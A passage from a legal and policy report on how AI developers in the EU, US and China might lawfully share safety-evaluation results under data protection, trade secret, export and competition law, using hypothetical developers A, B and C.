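The test has not changed, although the EU is considering new wording. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would have changed the GDPR's definition of personal data to say that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reported that a draft dated 20 February removed this change. In April the presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, also left it out because most delegations wanted it removed.

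The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to *Digital Rulebook* (2026), an article by the British law firm Lewis Silkin, the position keeps the existing definition of personal data but adds an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data is personal. The firm thinks the new article reflects EDPS v SRB. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), which draws on the privacy campaign group noyb, describes the change as a narrowing that would regularly put user IDs and IP addresses outside the GDPR. Both could be partly right, since a new article can affect how courts apply a definition without altering its text. The change is not yet law, and the European Parliament still has to adopt a position. EU leaders hope to finish the simplification packages by the end of 2027.

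### Who is responsible, and what must come out

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to use the data. Developer A is the controller of its own test records. If B receives transcripts from which people can be identified and uses them to improve its own safeguards, it becomes a controller too. Developers that design a test together may be joint controllers, and must then agree on who answers the testers' questions and requests.

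A controller needs one of six legal grounds under Article 6. Consent is a weak ground, because a contractor who depends on A for work may not feel free to refuse, and she could withdraw her consent later. Her contract justifies the records that A needs to pay and supervise her, but probably does not justify sending them to a rival. A's best ground is "legitimate interests". To rely on it, A must identify a genuine interest, such as warning others about a biological danger, show that serving it requires sharing this personal data, and weigh it against the contractor's own interests. B can act on the warning without knowing who typed the prompts, so A will rarely be able to justify sending names.

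Keeping and sharing customer conversations can be harder to justify. If they reveal someone's health, religion or political opinions, A also needs an exception under Article 9, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. The Council's position includes an Article 88bis, which, according to The Paypers, would presume that companies that use or train AI have an overriding legitimate interest. This might give A a firmer legal basis for keeping and sharing the conversations, but it would not authorise a transfer to China.

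Whatever legal ground A relies on, it must remove personal data that the recipient does not need. It would normally replace names with codes, delete account details and exact times, and search the text for information about anyone else. Anonymisation is a use of personal data, so it also needs a legal ground. The EDPB expects controllers to record how they anonymised the data and tested the result. A should separate the contractors' 200 transcripts from the other 800. If it handles them as one dataset and any part remains personal, the EDPB would apply the GDPR to all of it.

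The codes help B judge the result because they show which attempts came from the same person. B needs this information to see whether one skilled contractor produced most of the successes, which would make A's assumption that the attempts were independent doubtful. But linking 20 transcripts to one contractor also creates a larger and more distinctive record, which makes her easier to identify. A could instead give B only the number of attempts and successes for each coded tester, but without the transcripts B could not check whether the graders marked the answers correctly.

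### The routes out of the EU

The simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data to essentially the same standard as the EU. The sender then needs no special contract. The decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in the Latombe case in 2025. China has no adequacy decision.

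Without an adequacy decision, companies usually rely on the Commission's current standard contractual clauses, issued in 2021. The parties may add terms but cannot weaken the Commission's text. A company that receives the data for its own use promises to limit what it does with the data, to restrict onward transfers outside the EU and to cooperate with the relevant EU authority. The people in the records can enforce many of these promises, even though they did not sign the contract. The Frontier Model Forum's published terms give outsiders no similar rights.

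The clauses also require a transfer assessment, following the Schrems II judgment of 2020. The parties must assess whether the recipient's government could obtain the data in ways that EU law would not accept, and whether local law would prevent the recipient from complying with the clauses. If they find a problem, they must add safeguards that solve it or not transfer the data.

Certification is a newer alternative. National Technology News' *EU expands GDPR certification to support global data transfers* (2026) reported that the EDPB had accepted a scheme under which a recipient obtains a certificate before any transfer and signs binding commitments, including a commitment to cooperate with European regulators. The scheme might suit a developer that regularly receives evaluation data, but a certificate would not stop that developer's own government from demanding the data.

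Article 49 contains exceptions, known as derogations, for particular situations, but none is a sound basis for a permanent exchange. One allows a transfer if the person explicitly consents after learning of the risks. Another allows transfers that protect someone's life, but only if the person in the records is physically or legally unable to consent, which would rarely be true of a contractor A can contact. As a last resort, A can make a one-off transfer about a limited number of people for "compelling" legitimate interests, but it must inform the authority and the people concerned. If a warning is urgent, A can usually send it faster by leaving out the personal data.

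### The American rule on bulk data

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, is instead meant to keep data about Americans from foreign governments that might use it against the United States. It took effect on 8 April 2025, with further duties on compliance programmes and audits from 6 October. The rule names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers companies with their principal place of business in one of these countries, so it would apply to dealings with developer C.

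The rule normally applies only above certain thresholds, which count transactions with the same recipient over the previous 12 months.

| Kind of data | Amount that counts as bulk |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 US persons |
| Other human "omic" data, such as data on proteins | More than 1,000 US persons |
| Biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 US persons |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 US devices |
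| Health data | More than 10,000 US persons |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 US persons |
| Certain linked identifiers, such as a government ID number with a device number | More than 100,000 US persons |

When a dataset combines several kinds of data, the lowest relevant threshold applies. Certain data about US government personnel and sites has no threshold, so any amount is covered. "US persons" include American citizens anywhere and anyone in the United States.

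The American rule covers data above the bulk threshold even if the sender has anonymised, pseudonymised or encrypted it. Under EDPS v SRB, however, the same measures can take data outside the GDPR for its recipient. A company could therefore comply with European law and still break the American rule.

The rule prohibits data brokerage with covered companies. Data brokerage includes selling data, licensing access to it and similar commercial transactions. A free warning to C might fall outside this definition. A reciprocal exchange is riskier, because each side receives something of value. If A supplies bulk data to B through data brokerage, their contract must forbid B from passing it on to C in the same way, and A must report any breach it learns of. Wilful violations can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

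Most safety evaluations involve too few people to reach these thresholds. The most likely exceptions are large collections of customer conversations and biology tests that use human genomic data. Human genomic data reaches its threshold with information about 101 Americans.

### China's rules on sending data abroad

China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. Unlike the GDPR, it has no general ground of legitimate interests, so C would often need consent to use a tester's data. When C relies on consent, it must get separate consent before sending the data abroad. It must also assess the risks and tell the tester who will receive the data.

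The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) relaxed the procedures for exporting personal data in March 2024. Ordinary companies can now send non-sensitive personal information about fewer than 100,000 people a year abroad without a special procedure. They need a standard contract or a certificate for 100,000 to one million people, and a CAC security assessment for one million or more. Sensitive information, such as health or biometric data, requires a contract or certificate even for one person, and a security assessment for 10,000 or more. The count restarts each January. Operators of critical infrastructure face stricter rules.

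A safety evaluation by C with a few hundred testers would therefore usually need no special procedure if it contained no sensitive information. C could also return the Irish contractors' transcripts to A without a special procedure, as long as C had added no Chinese personal information or "important data".

China's Data Security Law, which took effect in September 2021, covers "important data", meaning data whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy, social stability or public health. A company needs a security assessment to export any amount of it, and the assessment can take 45 working days or longer. Under the 2024 rules, a company need not treat data as important unless the authorities have notified it or published a description that covers the data. Detailed evidence that a Chinese model can help with biological weapons could plausibly count as important data.

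Both laws also restrict disclosure to foreign authorities. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval, and Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal information. Article 36 could cover even a score that contains no personal data. These provisions would probably not prevent C from sending results to another developer, but they could stop it from giving its records to an Irish regulator that wanted to investigate what C had done with them.

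The GDPR's counterpart is Article 48, under which a foreign court order or official demand does not by itself justify handing over personal data. A Chinese company that signs the EU's standard clauses may therefore have to cooperate with the Irish regulator in ways that Chinese law forbids without approval. The transfer assessment has to address this conflict, which the two companies cannot resolve themselves.

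### The 200 transcripts

If A hired its contractors through an Irish subsidiary and the two companies decide together how to use the transcripts, the GDPR covers that use. If A had instead hired the contractors directly from California and had no office in the EU, it would be less clear whether the GDPR applied to A.

A's Irish subsidiary first has to send the transcripts to California. If A belongs to the EU–US Data Privacy Framework and its membership covers this kind of data, the adequacy decision is enough to allow the transfer. Otherwise, A and its subsidiary can use the standard clauses.

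The next transfer, from A to B, is easier because B is in France and already subject to the GDPR. The standard clauses do not restrict onward transfers into the EU. If the names remain in the transcripts, A still has to justify including them, and B must normally tell the contractors within a month that it has their data. Keeping the names would be reasonable for a small group whom B needed to interview about their methods, but unnecessary in most other cases.

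Sending the named transcripts to C would be much harder to defend. C could sign the standard clauses, but the parties would have to conclude that Chinese authorities could not obtain the data in ways incompatible with EU law. C would also have trouble promising full cooperation with the Irish regulator. Explicit consent might support a single transfer if the contractors were free to refuse.

Replacing the names with codes improves A's position with both recipients if neither can identify the contractors, but it may not remove the need for a transfer route to C. EDPS v SRB concerned the duty to inform people, and the Court did not decide whether a sender needs such a route when data is personal for the sender but anonymous for the recipient. The EDPB's draft requires the sender to keep meeting all its GDPR obligations, so A would be wise to use the standard clauses anyway. The Irish subsidiary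 should keep the key where C cannot access it.

| What A sends | To B in Paris | To C in Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with names | Possible with a legal ground and proper notice, but names are rarely necessary | Difficult to justify; perhaps a single transfer with explicit consent |
| Transcripts with codes | Probably anonymous for B if it cannot recognise the authors; still personal for A | Standard clauses and a transfer assessment are the safest course |
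| Total successes and attempts | GDPR normally does not apply | GDPR normally does not apply |

The American rule is unlikely to affect the contractors' 200 transcripts, because people in Ireland wrote them and they will not normally contain bulk data about Americans. A must still check the other 800, especially for genomic data. These privacy precautions do not make the 50 hazardous transcripts safe to send, since a laboratory protocol is just as dangerous without its author's name.

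### What data protection authorities can order

A contractor who objected to the transfer could complain to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. It can demand information, carry out data protection audits, order A to erase records and suspend transfers to C. For an unlawful transfer, it can impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Irish regulator has used these powers against transfers to China. In May 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million and ordered the company to suspend the transfers unless it made them comply with the GDPR within six months. Staff in China had viewed European users' data remotely, and the regulator found that TikTok had not shown that the data received equivalent protection. TikTok said it would appeal. By the same reasoning, A would be transferring the data if it gave C a login to read the transcripts on a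 server in Dublin.

These powers work best against a company with an office or customers in the EU. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Hangzhou developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company claimed European law did not apply to it. The authority could disrupt DeepSeek's business in Italy, but it could not search the company's servers in China. If C had no business in Europe, an EU regulator would find it easier to act against A for sending the data than against C for misusing it.

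If evaluation records containing personal data leak, the controller must currently report the breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. According to Lewis Silkin, the Council wants to extend the deadline to 96 hours and require reports only when the risk is high. Neither the current rule nor the proposal requires a report to the authority if someone steals a dangerous protocol that contains no personal data.

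The authority also cannot decide whether the evaluation was sound. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so the authority could make A correct a record that attributed an attack to the wrong contractor, but it could not make A correct a misleading success rate or make B respond to a warning. A lawful order for A to erase a transcript might even make the result harder to check.

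## Confidentiality and the terms of a sharing agreement

Data protection law would not stop developer A from sending out a dangerous laboratory protocol that contains no personal data. To keep such material confidential once B or C has it, A must rely on trade secret law and a contract. Trade secret law protects only information with commercial value. A contract can cover any information the parties choose, but it normally binds only those who sign it.

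### Why the data is secret

Evaluation data may need to be kept secret because it has commercial value, is hazardous, or would help someone attack a model. Each reason calls for different rules about who may see the data and for how long.

Commercial secrecy protects A's interests, so A can waive it at any time. A's test harness may have taken months to build, and a competitor could use it to improve a product. A government institute that sells no models is therefore a safer recipient than B. The harness loses value as methods improve, so the restriction on sharing it can expire after a few years.

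A weapons protocol endangers the public, so A's consent is not enough to justify releasing it. The protocol may also be just as dangerous in ten years. A rival with a strong biosecurity team might be a better recipient than a friendly institute with weak computer security. Even results without instructions can do harm. Thurnherr warns that leaked results could steer malicious actors towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising.

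Details of a working jailbreak need to stay secret only until developers have fixed the weakness. Before then, only the people who can fix it need to know them.

A contract that simply marked everything "confidential" could keep a jailbreak secret for years after it was fixed, or leave B free to publish a weapons protocol on the day the contract expired. If a transcript is sensitive for several reasons, each restriction should last as long as the reason for it.

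### What counts as a trade secret

Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), a trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) has a similar test. Information is a trade secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it or have easy access to it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. According to *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026), the directive gave the EU its first common definition and harmonised the civil remedies. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual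 property, notes that the definition follows the wording of the TRIPS Agreement, a World Trade Organization treaty that also binds the United States and China. A, B and C therefore start from similar definitions, although their courts may apply them differently.

A's private test harness would probably qualify as a trade secret. A's score might also qualify before release, because it would reveal to competitors how capable the next model is. The 50 hazardous transcripts are more doubtful, since being dangerous does not give them commercial value. If the steps in the transcripts came from published papers, specialists may already know them. A new combination of known steps can still be secret under the EU definition, but it would also need commercial value to qualify.

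A can lose trade secret protection by sharing carelessly. American courts have long accepted that an owner may reveal a trade secret in confidence without losing protection, but a recipient with no duty of confidence is free to repeat what it learns. *EU Trade Secrets Directive*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, explains that a company in the EU must show that it actively identified and protected its secrets, and the directive does not list which steps are enough. If A emailed its harness to B without an agreement, it would weaken its claim against B and everyone else.

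Once the information becomes public, a contract may be the owner's only remaining protection. In *Sandlin v. Johnson* (1944), a US appeals court explained that general disclosure ends the owner's right for the future, "except perhaps" against someone with a continuing contractual duty. B might therefore still have to keep its promise even though every other developer could use the harness freely.

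American law also strengthens contractual limits. Under the U.S. Code, using a trade secret without consent is misappropriation if the user knew, or had reason to know, that it came with a duty to limit its use. If B passed the harness to another company that knew about the restriction, A might have a claim against that company too. But A could not stop anyone from developing the same harness independently. Reverse engineering is also normally lawful, so the agreement should forbid B from reconstructing the harness from the transcripts.

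### What the agreement should contain

Because the Frontier Model Forum's contract is not public, the terms described here are proposals based on ordinary confidentiality agreements.

**Tiers of sensitivity.** The sender should assign each item to a tier, give the reason and set a date for reviewing it. Recipients should be able to challenge the choice. The tier may also depend on the result. For example, the Frontier Model Forum would normally publish which models a biology test covered, but not if this drew attention to an especially vulnerable one. The Forum found that many experts wanted to publish the techniques testers use to draw out a model's full ability, but others did not. It therefore suggests publishing general information, such as the number of hours spent, and sharing the details only within trusted networks.

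The agreement should name the individuals who may read restricted material, because "the receiving developer's safety team" could mean five people or fifty. At least one of them should have the authority to delay a release. Anyone who changes jobs should lose access the same day.

B should get A's written consent before giving restricted data to a contractor, a sister company or another developer, and the recipient should first accept the same terms. The agreement needs an exception for disclosures that the law requires, though B should warn A before making one where the law allows. It also needs an exception for whistleblowers. The European Parliament and Council did not want trade secret protection to prevent someone from revealing, in the public interest, misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity.

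The receiving developer should encrypt the shared data, keep it away from product development systems and delete it by an agreed date. Deletion is harder if the developer has used the data in training, because erasing a transcript does not remove what a model learned from it. The agreement should therefore either forbid training on the data or require the recipient to record which model versions it trained on the data. The developer that shared the data should keep the originals for several years so that someone can still investigate a disputed result.

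An access log should record who opened each file and when. If the developer sharing the results ran the log, it would see which findings interested the recipient most, which is commercially useful information. An independent host could keep the log instead and show the sharing developer only the entries relevant to a suspected breach.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that incident reporting deadlines set as if the cause were already known can produce premature and unreliable reports. B could avoid this by sending A a brief notice of a leak within 24 hours and a full account later. Prompt notice also helps A legally because, under the U.S. Code, a company that receives a trade secret by mistake can become liable for using it if it learns of the mistake before materially changing its position.

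Suppose A discovers that 60 of the 300 recorded successes were grading errors. The success rate falls from 30 to 24 per cent, and B may already have delayed a release because of the higher figure. The agreement should require A to send the correction to everyone who received the original result. Recipients should pass it on to anyone they shared the result with, and should have to tell A if they find an error themselves.

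A developer that shares evaluation results needs some way to find out whether the recipient is obeying the agreement, but the recipient will not want a competitor searching its systems. The agreement could instead give an independent auditor the right to inspect the recipient's logs and storage. It should set out what can trigger an audit, who pays for it and what the auditor may tell the developer that shared the results.

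A company that leaves the agreement should lose access to new data but remain bound by its duties over data already shared. It should still have to report leaks, send corrections and accept a final audit. Otherwise it could avoid awkward questions by leaving.

### The Forum's nine permitted uses

The Frontier Model Forum lets members use shared information only for the nine purposes below, and only for safety or security. The last column is this report's own inference about what a recipient might learn in the process.

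| Permitted use | What the recipient may do | What else it might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection and build profiles of attackers | Who is targeting its competitor |
| Safe development of models | Change safety-related training, including by generating synthetic data | Training methods that also make a product more reliable |
| Incident response | Prepare for particular threats | How its competitor organises its response |
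| Model evaluations | Improve safety benchmarks and red-teaming | How to get better performance from a model |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks | Which defences its competitor lacks |
| Safety research | Advance research and support independent evaluations | Which lines of research look promising |
| Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures | How its competitor decides when to release a model |
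| Monitoring and detection systems | Detect intrusions, unusual behaviour and misuse | How its competitor monitors customers |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems | Where its competitor's systems may be weak |

A recipient could obey these rules and still gain a commercial advantage. Suppose B uses A's harness to test whether its own model can help with biological weapons, which is a permitted use. B's engineers notice that one arrangement of tools and prompts makes the model much better at planning laboratory work. The rules forbid building that arrangement into a paid research assistant, but the engineers will remember it, and it may influence their next design without anyone deciding to copy it.

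The law does not draw a clear line here. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for American juries, allows that information an employee has memorised may be a trade secret. EU law excludes the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work. A would struggle to prove whether memorised information or ordinary experience and skills had shaped B's product.

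Some permitted uses are themselves commercially valuable. Thurnherr points out that research into making AI systems safer also makes them more reliable, and customers will pay for reliability. B could also learn from A's score that A's next model is unusually strong in biology, and launch its own sooner. None of the nine permitted uses covers this, but A would find it almost impossible to prove why B had changed its schedule.

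B could reduce the problem by letting its safety staff, but not its product staff, read the data. It should also record what it knew before reading A's material and what it changed afterward. These records would help A detect misuse and help B show that it had developed something independently. But the separation cannot be complete, because a warning is useful only if it reaches the people who decide whether to release a model. The rules can still prevent obvious copying, but a company that shares its methods should expect competitors to learn something from them.

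### What happens after a breach

Suspension is the quickest remedy. The other parties stop sending data to the company they suspect while someone investigates. Expulsion is more severe but can backfire, because the expelled company still knows what it has read and the others no longer receive its warnings. The remaining members may also worry more about losing a major contributor than about the breach. The agreement should let the parties suspend a company's access to sensitive data while still sending it urgent warnings.

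A could also claim damages, but it would have to prove its loss. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged that this is difficult when a trade secret has no market value. The parties can avoid some of the difficulty by agreeing in advance on a sum for each kind of breach. The sum should be a reasonable estimate of the loss, since American courts may refuse to enforce a penalty and French courts can reduce an excessive one.

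Arbitration is probably the best way to settle a cross-border dispute. A and C could agree to arbitration in Singapore, where arbitrators would hear the case in private and issue a binding award. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States, France and China, must enforce foreign awards, with limited exceptions. If C refused to pay, A could ask a Chinese court to enforce the award against C's assets there. The court could refuse if C had not received proper notice or if enforcement would violate Chinese public policy, but it would not normally decide the dispute again. No comparable treaty would help A enforce a California court's judgment in China.

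The United States and China both apply the Convention only to commercial relationships, so the agreement should describe the exchange as commercial. The agreement should also let the parties ask a court directly for an urgent order to stop a leak, because the Convention is less clear about temporary orders.

Damages are a poor remedy for a leak of hazardous information. If one of the 50 transcripts leaked from B, A might lose no sales and so have little to claim. The harm could come years later and fall on people in another country, and nobody could retrieve every copy. A large sum of damages agreed in advance might encourage B to be careful, but a court could strike it out if it had little connection to A's loss. For the most dangerous material, A should rely on limiting access rather than on damages.

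People who did not sign the agreement, such as the victims of an attack, B's customers or C's government, usually cannot enforce it. They may not even learn of a breach, because arbitration is normally private. The EU's standard clauses for personal data show that companies can give outsiders enforceable rights. Developers could similarly let a public institute enforce the terms on hazardous information and require the parties to publicly disclose when arbitrators find a breach. Developers may resist both measures, since each would expose them to claims from non-members.

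### When a public body holds the data

A private contract does not bind a government institute that has not signed it. Article 78 of the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, partly fills this gap by requiring the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. The Act's *Recital 167* lists trade secrets and national security among the interests they must protect, so the duty can cover a hazardous transcript even if it has no commercial value.

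Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, authorities may request only the information they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. They may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only under arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. If developer B gave developer A's data to a French regulator applying the Act, the regulator could not forward it to a Chinese regulator without such an arrangement. But Article 78 would not cover data that A volunteered to an institute for a purpose unrelated to the Act.

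Margoni and King (2026) observe that Article 78 makes the confidentiality of trade secrets subject to the Trade Secrets Directive's rules on lawful disclosure and the public interest. A developer cannot withhold information from an authority just by calling it a trade secret.

In the United States, much may depend on what the agency promised when it received the data. Monsanto, a chemicals company, spent more than $23.6 million producing the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register pesticides. It objected when the law allowed the EPA to disclose the data and use it to assess competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that the Constitution protects such data as property if state law treats it as a trade secret. But the court found that Monsanto could expect secrecy only for data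 submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, when the law explicitly guaranteed it. A should therefore get a written promise from CAISI before submitting anything.

The pesticide law also offers a possible model for AI. After Congress amended it in 1978, a company had ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients. For 15 years, the EPA could use most other data from one company to assess another's product only if the second company offered to pay. If they could not agree on a price, either could go to binding arbitration. The EPA could disclose safety data to qualified members of the public, but not to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the company that submitted the data consented. A similar law for AI could require B to pay A for tests that helped a regulator assess B's model, but the rule on foreign companies would stop B from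 seeing the data without A's permission.

Public bodies must also answer freedom of information requests. The directive on trade secrets does not override EU laws on public access to documents. Under those laws, EU institutions can withhold documents to protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. They must withhold documents whose release would endanger public security, even if there is a public interest in disclosure. The American Freedom of Information Act has exemptions for confidential commercial information and classified information, but none for information that is simply dangerous. An unclassified transcript with no commercial value could therefore be hard to withhold, even if its contents are dangerous. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Frontier Model Forum's executive director asked Congress for clearer guidance on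 when information that companies voluntarily give to agencies may become public.

### Terms for developer A

The terms below show how A could treat its score, its method and its 50 hazardous transcripts differently. The numbers are illustrative. A would first remove the testers' names and get any government permission it needed.

| Term | Score and outline of the method | Full method and test harness | 50 hazardous transcripts |
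|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | Public, unless the score confirms a specific new threat | Trusted network | Private |
| Recipients | Anyone, including B and C | Five named evaluators and one senior executive at each company that signs | Two named biosecurity specialists at a company that needs them for a particular decision |
| Permitted uses | Any | Safety evaluations and safeguards; no product development | Checking the result or fixing a safeguard; no model training |
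| Onward transfer | Unrestricted | With A's written consent or where the law requires it | Only where the law requires it |
| Storage | Unrestricted | Encrypted, with an access log; deletion after two years | Read on an independent host's computers; no downloads |
| End of secrecy | Immediate | After three years, or earlier if A publishes the method | No fixed date; A reviews the restriction every year |
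| Leak or misuse | Does not apply | Notice within 24 hours; suspension; agreed damages | Immediate notice and suspension; urgent court order |

Most recipients would not need the hazardous transcripts. A could instead describe which stages of the work its model helped with, without giving the instructions. B could still check the other 950 transcripts. Even if all 50 hazardous transcripts were of successes, B could examine 250 of the 300 successes and all 700 failures.

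The same terms could apply to B and C, but A would find it harder to check how C stored the harness. Keeping the transcripts on an independent host's computers would reduce that problem, but a specialist could still memorise a protocol or photograph the screen. A should refuse access if it does not trust the people who would read the transcripts.

### Whether secrecy hides embarrassment

A could also use these terms to hide a result that was merely embarrassing. An Oxford Law Blogs article (2025) identified trade secrecy claims as a difficulty in enforcing the AI Act. Something similar may already happen with training data. Belfield notes that companies often call their training datasets commercially sensitive, while others allege that openness would expose copied material and give evidence to people who want to sue.

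The legal definition could be abused. The European Parliament and Council explained that information has commercial value if, for example, its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests. Disclosing a poor safety result could easily do that. A court might find that A had no legitimate interest in hiding the result, but someone would first have to know that it existed.

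A can disclose that it is withholding documents without revealing their contents. It could publish a register that gives the number and type of withheld documents, the reason for each restriction and the date A will review it. For example, A might record that the 50 transcripts contain steps towards a biological weapon and that two outside specialists have read them. Belfield similarly suggests that a company state publicly whether its computer security is sufficient and give the details only to trusted bodies such as its home government.

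The agreement should allow secrecy for reasons of commercial value, hazard or model security, but not to avoid damage to reputation. This fits the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They promised to be open about how they assess and manage risks, with exceptions only where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society.

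Sometimes even the register would reveal too much. The Frontier Model Forum would use only trusted networks to share the fact that a model can be exploited, even without naming the model or the method. A could tell the other parties to the agreement immediately and delay the public entry until it had fixed the weakness.

A could still lie about its reasons, and readers of the register would not know until someone independent examined the documents. But most embarrassing results would be harder to hide than they are now, because A would have to admit to withholding something and give a specific reason that others could later prove false.

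## Competition law, export controls and state permission

A contract can set out what A and B owe each other, but it cannot make their exchange lawful. Competition authorities may object because the companies are rivals, and a government may object because one of them is foreign. Customers can also sue. In September 2026, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

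### Why an exchange between rivals can break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts usually apply this rule to exchanges of information, and they look at what the rivals exchanged and how many companies share the market. Few companies build frontier models, which makes an exchange between them legally riskier.

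Safety is a weak defence for an agreement to restrict competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected any defence based on the claim that competition itself is harmful. A and B would have a stronger defence if they argued that the exchange helps each of them make a safer product.

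Technical cooperation between competitors can also lead to an antitrust suit. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large American car makers, which had shared work on pollution controls for years. It accused them of agreeing to delay those controls so that none of them would have to compete on cleaner cars, and the companies settled.

A legal commentary on Mondaq applies this distinction to AI. It treats attack indicators, model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques as safer to share, and model capabilities, release dates, training investment and the pace of development as riskier. The table applies the same reasoning to what A might tell B. Its ratings are inferences rather than legal rulings.

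| What A tells B | Risk under competition law | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A working jailbreak and how to block it | Low | B can fix its own model and learns little about A's plans |
| How A ran its biology test | Low to moderate | B can test better, but may learn how A builds products |
| The score of a model already on sale | Low | B could test the model itself |
| The score of an unreleased model | Moderate | B learns how strong A's next product is |
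| A's planned release date | High | B can adjust its own launch |
| A proposal that both companies wait | Very high | The two would be agreeing not to compete |

A biology score also reveals something about A's next product, but A can limit this by leaving out the model's name, its other abilities and its release date. B can then lawfully decide on its own whether to delay its model, but the two companies would risk breaching competition law if they made that decision together.

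Competition law makes it harder to hold a developer to account for ignoring a warning. A developer can warn a competitor, but it cannot safely ask the competitor to promise a delay, or even to explain how the warning changed its launch plans. Someone who does not compete with the recipient should make those requests.

The intermediary must also be careful about what it passes on. If a third-party evaluator told B when A planned to release a model, the evaluator's independence would not make the message lawful. In July 2026 a US appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through shared software. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the court emphasised that the hotels allegedly gave the software current, non-public data, knowing that their competitors did the same. A year earlier, another appeals court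 had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels.

### The 2014 statement on cybersecurity

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce American competition law, addressed a similar problem, companies' reluctance to warn competitors about cyberattacks. They issued a policy statement explaining that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. For example, a company could describe the signature of a piece of malware without revealing its own prices, output or business plans.

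The statement is a good guide to sharing information about jailbreaks, data poisoning and attackers' methods. It offers much less guidance on sharing a finding that a model has become better at biology, because that finding concerns what the product can do. It also does not settle whether rivals may discuss release dates or a slower pace. The statement describes only how the two federal agencies intend to use their powers. Courts may find it persuasive, but states and private plaintiffs can still sue.

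Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. The Act's definition of an indicator includes methods of defeating a security control, which might cover a jailbreak but almost certainly not a model's score on a weapons evaluation. Congress set the Act to expire in September 2025 and has since extended it for short periods, so a company should check that it is still in force before relying on it.

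Joint research has some protection too. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures. If the partners notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses rather than triple that amount. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, describes this protection as only partial for companies that want to slow development together.

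In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the agencies were working on new ones.

### The dispute over an exemption

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, started the dispute on 12 September 2026 with an essay calling for the industry to slow down. CBS News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* that he wanted the government to mediate between the laboratories, or at least issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation.

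The request later grew, or officials at least understood it to be larger. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, October 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. That is a much larger request than protection for discussing test results.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that established companies might use both to keep out competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws cover dangerous or defective products and that AI is not exempt from them.

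Stanley Woodward, who temporarily leads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law could allow coordination on safety. He referred to the 2014 statement and offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said companies did not need to coordinate to make their products safe. He added that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

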